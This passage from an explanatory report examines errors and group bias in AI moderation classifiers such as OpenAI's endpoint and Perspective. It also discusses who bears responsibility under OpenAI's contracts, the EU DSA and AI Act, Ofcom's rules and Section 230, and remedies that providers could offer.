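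The models also differed in how they scored slurs in friendly sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people". For anti-Black slurs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 and those of OpenAI's endpoint from 0.018 to 0.142. Lenient scoring is better for people who use a reclaimed word among themselves, but it also lets trolls post the word freely as long as the rest of the sentence is polite.

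These results suggest that the current OpenAI model relies less on the mere presence of a group's name than the services in the 2024 audit did. But the tests did not repeat that audit. They used template sentences and covered only hate speech, so they provide little evidence of how the model handles long comments or the kind of implied hate in ToxiGen.

### Fiction and other legitimate uses

False positives can also affect subjects unrelated to hate. Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, collected 3,309 episode synopses from 100 popular American television shows and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a script from each. OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 18.6% of the GPT-3.5 scripts and 17.2% of the GPT-4 scripts. It also flagged 69% of 81 real scripts from the same shows, including half of those rated TV-PG (parental guidance suggested). Violence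 was a common reason for flagging.

Most of these flags are probably correct under OpenAI's own definition, which covers depictions of violence and makes no exception for fiction. A full script also has many more passages that could trigger a flag than a forum post does. The study is better evidence that OpenAI's taxonomy fits ordinary entertainment poorly than that the classifier is inaccurate. A screenwriting tool that blocked every flagged text would still reject a lot of harmless work.

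In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) examined whether harmless texts about some groups are wrongly flagged more often than others. They measured "speech suppression" by dividing the false positive rate for texts about a group by the rate for all texts. A value of 2 means that harmless texts about the group are flagged twice as often as harmless texts overall. For services that return only scores, they compared median scores instead. They tested Perspective, Google, OpenAI, Llama Guard and a moderation prompt for Claude on about 544,000 comments and other short texts, and on nearly 24,000 longer texts, mostly plots of films and television episodes. They counted a plot as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds.

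OpenAI's worst result on the short texts was 2.19, for religions other than Christianity. On the longer texts it was 5.05, for men. OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged about 3% of the longer texts overall, so it wrongly flagged roughly 15% of those about men. Films about men may contain more fighting, and Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this from bias against men. In a regression that controlled for other groups, text length and source, harmless texts about non-Christian religions still had about three times the odds of being flagged by OpenAI's endpoint.

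The services also tended to flag texts about groups in ways that match stereotypes. They were more likely to flag a text for self-harm if it was about disability, and for sexual content if it was about sexual orientation, whether gay or straight. A disability charity could reduce the self-harm flags by raising the threshold for that category alone, but it would then miss some users who are at risk.

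Perspective treated groups the most evenly of the five, with a worst value of 1.58, for LGBT people. Proebsting and colleagues attribute this to Jigsaw's long work on the problem. They may be right, but more than four-fifths of the short texts came from a collection Jigsaw had published, so this test favoured Perspective, as Civil Comments did.

Therapy may be even harder for these classifiers, since clients have to be able to talk about suicide, abuse and sex. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran real therapy sessions through OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. They warn that organisations may run into limits when building AI therapists.

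### How far OpenAI's synthetic examples worked

OpenAI includes contrasting pairs of synthetic sentences in its training data to address identity bias, but it does not publish false positive rates for each group.

Part of Proebsting and colleagues' data consists of templates in which only the identity word changes, much like OpenAI's own synthetic sentences. OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged none of the harmless templates about men, women, Christians, disabled people, or white or non-white people. But it flagged harmless templates about LGBT people at 3.59 times the overall rate, and those about straight people at 1.83 times.

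The method evidently works for some groups, but it corrects only how the classifier scores a group's name. In longer, natural texts, the name appears with other words that the classifier has also learned to associate with harm. Proebsting and colleagues probably tested an older model, because they first published their results in the month that OpenAI released the current one.

### Languages other than English

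A classifier can do worse in another language in two ways. It may give every text in that language a higher or lower score, or it may be less able to tell harmful texts from harmless ones.

*From One to Many* (2024) translated 50 hateful English sentences into Portuguese, and Perspective scored 34 of them higher in Portuguese than in English, more than chance would normally produce. All the sentences were hateful, so the higher scores were not errors, but they show that a threshold chosen on English comments has a different effect on Portuguese ones. Perspective also distinguished hate speech from other text less well in Portuguese. Buzelin, Aquino and colleagues (2024) measured a ROC AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.942 in English. Their own classifier did better after training on as few as 100 Portuguese messages, so a small site with some labelled posts may be able to get better results by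 training its own.

OpenAI responds to concerns about language by reporting gains across forty languages, but these gains compare the new model with the old one and don't show how well it handles Telugu compared with English. Performance in a language can improve sixfold and still be far behind performance in English. A developer with Telugu-speaking users should label a few hundred of those users' messages before trusting the classifier's scores.

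### What outside queries can and cannot establish

All these researchers worked from outside, sending text to the classifiers and recording the results. This method can establish a disparity without any knowledge of how a classifier was trained. For example, if the same sentence scores 0.24 higher with "gay" in it, the classifier treats the two versions differently. Outside queries can even reveal a hidden threshold.

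Outside tests provide much weaker evidence of why a classifier treats groups or languages differently than of whether it does. SHAP identifies the words that raise a score but not how the classifier came to react to them. Skewed training labels are a likely explanation, but only the provider can check. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool* tried to explain why Perspective gave German text such high scores. The researchers considered whether the classifier confused German words with English ones, such as "die", which means "the" in German, but they found no words that caused this confusion. They also ruled out letters like "ä", because texts in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese did not get similarly high scores, and the cause remained unknown.

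A study may also define harmful speech differently from the classifier it tests. *Digital Guardians* (2025), which tested comments from German online newspapers, counted any flag from OpenAI's classifier as a finding of hate speech. But the classifier can also flag a comment for violence, for example because it describes a stabbing in detail. An error rate calculated this way partly measures the difference between the two definitions.

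Audits are least able to measure harm on a live site. Half the texts in the 2025 audit were hateful, a higher share than on almost any forum. The audit also could not account for the thresholds sites use or what happens after a post is flagged. Suppose a service wrongly flags 4% of harmless posts about gay people and 1% of other harmless posts. A site that deletes flagged posts automatically will wrongly remove posts about gay people at four times the rate of other posts. On a site where moderators read every flagged post first, the same errors may only delay those posts. Only the site has the records needed to tell which of these is happening.

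### Whether a different threshold would help

Hartmann and colleagues suggest that badly chosen thresholds may explain some of the errors they found, because ROC AUC was often higher than accuracy. In the clearest case, Perspective ranked the sentences in ToxiGen fairly well, with a ROC AUC of 0.829, but classified only 61.6% of them correctly. Many hateful sentences scored higher than harmless ones but still too low to be flagged.

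A lower threshold would catch more of them, at a price. If the scores of hateful and harmless sentences each formed a bell curve with the same spread, the best threshold would classify about 75% correctly and make both kinds of error about 25% of the time. On a forum with 100 posts of implied hate among 10,000, the change would look like this:

| | Threshold in the audit | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
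| Hateful posts caught | 25 | 75 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 119 | 2,475 |

A real forum would probably see fewer false flags, because ToxiGen's harmless sentences are all about minorities and most forum posts are not. Even so, few sites would accept a similar trade-off.

Changing the threshold does not help a service that ranks texts badly. Google's service had a ROC AUC of 0.522 on HateXplain, which is close to guessing, so raising its threshold would remove flags from nearly equal proportions of hateful and harmless posts.

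Unequal treatment of groups is harder to fix than a threshold that is too high for everyone. Setting a separate, higher threshold for posts that contain the word "gay" would not fully solve the problem. The auditors found that identity words generally raised the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones, which were already near the maximum. Suppose harmless posts average 0.10 and hateful ones 0.80, and the word "gay" raises these averages to 0.34 and 0.85. The gap shrinks from 0.70 to 0.51, so more of the scores overlap, and any threshold for these posts will produce more mistakes than the ordinary threshold does for everyone else. Separate thresholds are more promising for a language in which all scores are simply too high, though they would not fix Perspective's weaker ranking in Portuguese.

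## Who is responsible when a classifier is wrong

Some errors will remain whatever threshold a site chooses. The provider supplies the score and the developer decides what happens to the post, so each can blame the other for a mistake. European law largely settles who must answer to the person whose post was removed, but it does much less to make anyone correct the classifier.

### One deleted post

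Suppose that a gardening forum in Dublin runs on software from another company, which has built OpenAI's moderation endpoint into it. A member writes: "My brother calls gay people disgusting. He's wrong, and I told him so." This is counter-speech, which all five services in the 2025 audit sometimes flagged by mistake. The endpoint gives the post 0.62 for hate and flags it, and the software deletes it. (The forum, the post and the score are invented.)

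| | What they know | What they can change | Whom they must give a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member (user) | What he meant, and the forum's published rules | His wording | Nobody |
| Forum (platform) | Its own rules, and that the software deleted the post | The rules, and whether the post comes back | The member |
| Software company (developer) | The score, and what its code does with a flag | The threshold, and whether a moderator looks first | The forum, if their contract requires it |
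| OpenAI (provider) | The training labels, the annotators' instructions and the built-in threshold | The classifier | Nobody in this chain |

A forum that writes its own software is both platform and developer. Even then, it knows only the rule it meant to enforce, such as "no hate speech". The classifier applied a rule that comes partly from OpenAI's short definition and partly from many labelled examples that the forum has never seen.

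The evidence can also disappear, because OpenAI keeps no log of calls to the standalone endpoint. This protects the member's privacy, but it means only the developer can save the score and the name of the model version. OpenAI suggests using the results for audit trails. A developer who hasn't saved them can resubmit the post, but the "latest" model may have changed since the deletion and may return a different score.

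The forum can restore the post in a minute. It can also raise its threshold or have a moderator check every hate flag to avoid deleting similar posts. Only OpenAI can retrain the model, and it does not know that the post was deleted.

### What the contracts say

OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. But the same guide recommends starting with the `flagged` field "for a first-pass decision", and OpenAI's child-safety guide lists "Block or filter content" as the first use for the results. A developer who deletes every flagged post is therefore following only part of OpenAI's advice.

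The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for using outputs and for judging whether they are accurate enough. Three other clauses determine who pays if something goes wrong.

OpenAI guarantees only that the service will work, in all material respects, as its documentation describes. In that documentation, a flag means only that the model classifies the content as potentially harmful, so it would be hard to call a wrong flag a breach of that guarantee.

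The agreement also caps each side's liability at what the customer paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A developer who used only the free endpoint would have paid nothing, so the cap would be zero. One who had spent $20,000 on text generation in that period could recover at most $20,000, and would have to seek it through arbitration.

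Finally, the customer has to defend OpenAI against other people's claims about the customer's application or content, and the cap does not apply to this. If the gardener sued OpenAI over his post, the software company would probably have to handle the case and pay any damages. OpenAI's promise to protect customers mainly covers intellectual property. Its service terms let it withhold that protection from a customer who ignored a relevant filter, but a customer who follows a filter gets no protection if the filter is wrong.

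OpenAI's contractual advice on human review has weakened. The August 2023 terms told customers to evaluate output "including by utilizing human review as appropriate", but the May 2025 agreement omits that phrase. The child-safety guide still calls for people to be involved, but adds that its recommendations are not "a universal standard of care". That disclaimer could matter in a negligence case, where a court may consider what a careful company would normally do.

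A newer agreement, in force since January 2026, still disclaims any warranty that the service will meet customers' requirements, according to ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements*. ConductAtlas counts similar clauses at 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks, so moving to another provider is unlikely to bring much better terms. Downloading a model is unlikely to either, since the Apache 2.0 licence on gpt-oss-safeguard offers it "as is" and leaves users to decide whether it suits their purpose.

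Such terms seem reasonable for a free service, because a company that had to pay for every wrong flag would soon stop offering it. But they give OpenAI little financial reason to fix mistakes that only it can fix.

### What EU law requires of the platform

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates companies that carry, store or publish other people's content. The forum is one of them. OpenAI's endpoint probably is not, because it returns a score and neither stores nor publishes the post. Four articles matter most to the gardener:

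| Article | What the platform must do | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Describe its moderation tools in its terms, including algorithms and human review, and enforce its rules with due regard for users' rights | Covered |
| 15 | Report at least once a year on its moderation, including how accurate its automated tools are | Exempt |
| 17 | Give the user clear and specific reasons for a removal, and say whether it used automation | Covered |
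| 20 | Accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and not decide them by automation alone | Exempt |

A small firm has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. If the Dublin forum is that small, the gardener has a right to a reason but not a formal appeal. Article 12 still entitles him to a way of contacting the forum that is not purely automated. So the sites that depend most on a ready-made classifier have the fewest duties to check it.

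Article 17 is hard to satisfy honestly with a classifier score alone, because "Your post scored 0.62 for hate" doesn't explain why the post broke a rule. Someone has to read the post to write a real explanation, and if the classifier was wrong, they would discover that the post broke no rule. A platform can avoid this review by sending everyone the same sentence about hate speech, which hides the mistake from both the platform and the user. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes a public database, run by the European Commission, that also collects larger platforms' statements, but identical statements would not reveal which removals were wrong.

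Platforms lack more of the facts they need when they report under Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act. They must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools (quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) object that the Act does not define accuracy or specify what data to measure it on, and they warn that this vagueness lets platforms file deficient reports.

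OpenAI does not publish error rates for its flags, so a platform cannot copy them into its report. Even if OpenAI did, the rates would describe its own test data rather than the platform's posts. A platform can estimate precision to within about five percentage points by having people check 400 randomly chosen flagged posts. Estimating recall takes far more work. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also report accuracy separately for each official EU language, and OpenAI does not publish accuracy by language.

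Counting successful appeals can understate how often a classifier is wrong. Suppose a platform deletes 1,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly, and 30 people appeal and 20 get their posts back. The successful appeals would suggest an error rate of 2%, when the real one is 20%. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* tries to work out from Meta's disclosures how often its systems were wrong, and concludes that such counts are never enough unless people also judge the decisions themselves.

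Zornetta (2026) reports that critics have long regarded platforms' transparency reports as public relations, and considers the independent audits under Article 37 one of the Act's most significant innovations. Only the largest platforms have to undergo these audits. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, but a supplier such as OpenAI has to cooperate only if its contract requires it. When the Commission suspects a very large platform of breaking the rules, it can, unlike an auditor, also demand information from other companies likely to have it.

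### Where the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act adds few duties for ordinary content moderation. A moderation classifier meets the Act's definition of an AI system, but the heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, and Annex III's list of these includes hiring, credit and policing but not content moderation. The transparency rules in Article 50 cover things like chatbots and generated images, so they don't apply to a model that only returns scores. The Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. OpenAI's classifier is probably too specialised to count as general-purpose, though the answer is less clear for gpt-oss-safeguard.

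A developer can change this by using the classifier for another purpose. Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so an employer who ran staff messages through the endpoint to identify harassers could be making high-risk use of it. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes an AI system this way takes on the legal duties of its provider. The employer would then have to document and test a classifier whose training data it has never seen. The original provider must help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. If a sentence in OpenAI's documentation ruled them out, the employer could have to meet these duties without the information it needs.

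### Ofcom's position on detection technology

The DSA forbids governments from making platforms monitor everything their users post. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025) points out that Britain is moving away from that approach, because the Online Safety Act requires platforms to take preventive measures. Ofcom, the regulator, recommends specific measures in codes of practice. A platform that follows the code counts as having complied with its duties, but it may choose other measures if it can show that they meet those duties.

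In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that some platforms use automated tools to detect a range of harms, including fraud and illegal suicide content. Its decisions of 16 November 2026 are narrower. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends tools for finding new child abuse images, and hash matching for known abuse images and terrorist content. It leaves a broader range of harms to a consultation in spring 2027. These decisions therefore do not recommend that British platforms run a general text classifier such as OpenAI's endpoint.

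The new recommendations are not yet in force. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the minister Murray (2026) explained that Parliament has 40 days to object and that, if it does not, Ofcom can issue the codes, which take effect 21 days later. The recommendations, like the duties in the Act itself, are addressed to platforms. Section 10 requires a platform to explain in its terms what kind of proactive technology it uses to deal with illegal content, when it uses it and how it works. A platform that rents a classifier can easily explain what kind it uses and when, but it can only repeat what the provider has published about how the classifier works.

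Britain also has a scheme that examines the technology's maker directly. Ofcom can order a platform to use accredited technology against terrorist content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA), and the maker has to submit evidence to get that accreditation. Under Ofcom's draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA* (2026), assessors give each answer 5 points for robust evidence, 1 for evidence with notable limitations, and otherwise 0. They convert the total for each objective to a score out of 100. The pass mark is 80 for performance metrics and 40 for every other objective. The maker must also average at least 60 in each of four areas: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. If there were five questions on performance metrics, for example, the maker would need robust evidence for four of them.

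Several of the draft's objectives would suit the Dublin forum. They require the maker to look for demographic bias, make the classifier's decisions understandable to companies likely to use it, maintain performance through updates and consider customers' feedback. But the draft sets no maximum false positive rate. It requires evidence that the maker measured the rate and used the results to decide that the technology was suitable, so a well-documented classifier could pass while a more accurate one with poor records failed.

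Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing in favour of an audit of evidence, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. The scheme does not cover hate speech or self-harm, and accreditation does not mean Ofcom endorses a product.

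### Immunity in the United States

A gardener in Ohio would have much weaker rights. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability when they remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable, even if the US Constitution protects that speech. It also protects them from most claims over harmful user posts they failed to remove.

The same section covers anyone who gives others "the technical means to restrict access" to such material. That closely describes a moderation endpoint, so OpenAI would probably be immune as well. The immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, for example, and some courts have allowed claims that a website broke a specific promise to a user. But no general federal law gives the member a right to an explanation or an appeal. In the US, whether anyone is held responsible for the deletion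 depends mostly on what the forum has promised its members.

### The human-rights critique

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on the rights of civil society groups, studied moderation by large language models. In *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, it warns that platforms have adopted these models largely without scrutiny and with no known systematic assessment of their effects on human rights. The full report (Wisniak, 2025) has a chapter on people's rights to participate and to obtain a remedy. At a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum, ECNL also named the concentration of power as one of the most pressing issues (IGF, *Generative AI and LLMs in Content Moderation Rights and Risks*, 2025).

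If many sites share a classifier, a person can win an appeal on one site and have the same kind of post removed on another. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, found that this can happen within a single company. In 2022 it considered a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that Meta had wrongly added to a bank of images for automatic removal. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% succeeded, but Meta did not take the cartoon out of the bank until the Board took up the case.

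Meta did not connect its image bank to its appeals system, even though it owned both. When a platform uses another company's moderation endpoint, the provider runs the classifier and the platform handles appeals, so the platform has to pass any correction on to the provider. In an earlier case, about a breast cancer awareness post that Instagram's software had removed, the Board recommended telling users when automation is responsible, letting them appeal to a person and auditing a sample of automated removals. A platform can do all three without its provider, but it cannot use what it learns to fix the classifier.

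Providers can reply that platforms choose their tools and should remain accountable for how they use them. The forum could review flagged posts before deleting them. OpenAI receives only one sentence, while the forum can see the whole conversation and knows its own rules. If platforms could blame their suppliers, users would have to pursue a company they had never dealt with.

This is convincing for the gardener's post, but not for a pattern of errors across thousands of sites. A small forum sees too few posts to notice that a classifier tends to flag counter-speech, and even if it noticed, it could only work around the problem or stop using the classifier. Under the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, which are not binding, companies should address harms linked to their products through business relationships as well as those they cause themselves. Responsibility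 should depend on who can act, so the platform should answer to the user for each decision, and the provider should answer to its customers for errors that recur across sites.

### Remedies that providers could offer

The easiest remedy is for labs to publish the threshold for each category, together with precision and recall at that threshold on a described test set. Publishing the thresholds might help people who want to evade the filter, but Fasching and Lelkes have already estimated the hate threshold from outside, so secrecy protects little. The error rates matter more, because a small forum could use them to estimate whether one in ten flags or nine in ten would be wrong on similar traffic. They would not replace a platform's own measurements.

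OpenAI could also give developers better notice of changes with little effort. Under the May 2025 agreement, it has to email customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract. An upgrade that shifts every score but improves accuracy overall probably does not count as a reduction. OpenAI could announce each change to the model behind the "latest" name in advance and publish old and new scores for a fixed set of texts, which would show developers roughly how far to move their thresholds.

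Auditors need access to OpenAI's records mainly to find the causes of errors, such as labelling instructions that treat quoted insults as hate. If every large platform's auditor requested the same records, they would duplicate each other's work. OpenAI could instead commission one audit and share the results with all its customers, much as makers submit evidence once under the British scheme. It already does something similar for security, letting customers request an independent auditor's report once a year.

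The most direct remedy in the gardener's case is a way to report errors. OpenAI's guide to the endpoint does not describe one, and without logs the company cannot find the mistakes itself. A developer could submit a wrongly flagged post with the member's consent, or remove personal details from it first. OpenAI would have to check the reports, since organised groups could use them to get real abuse treated as harmless. It would also have to reply, or developers would soon stop sending reports. Even a few hundred verified reports could reveal a pattern that no single forum's operators could see, and correcting it would benefit every customer.

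Notice before closure matters because many sites could lose their moderation on the same day. The May 2025 agreement sets no minimum notice period for changes. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for Perspective ten months before its shutdown date, which gives an attentive developer time to choose a replacement and run both classifiers on the same posts. A provider could promise a year's notice. Small sites would still need a warning in the API's replies as well as by email, because the person who set up the connection may have left.
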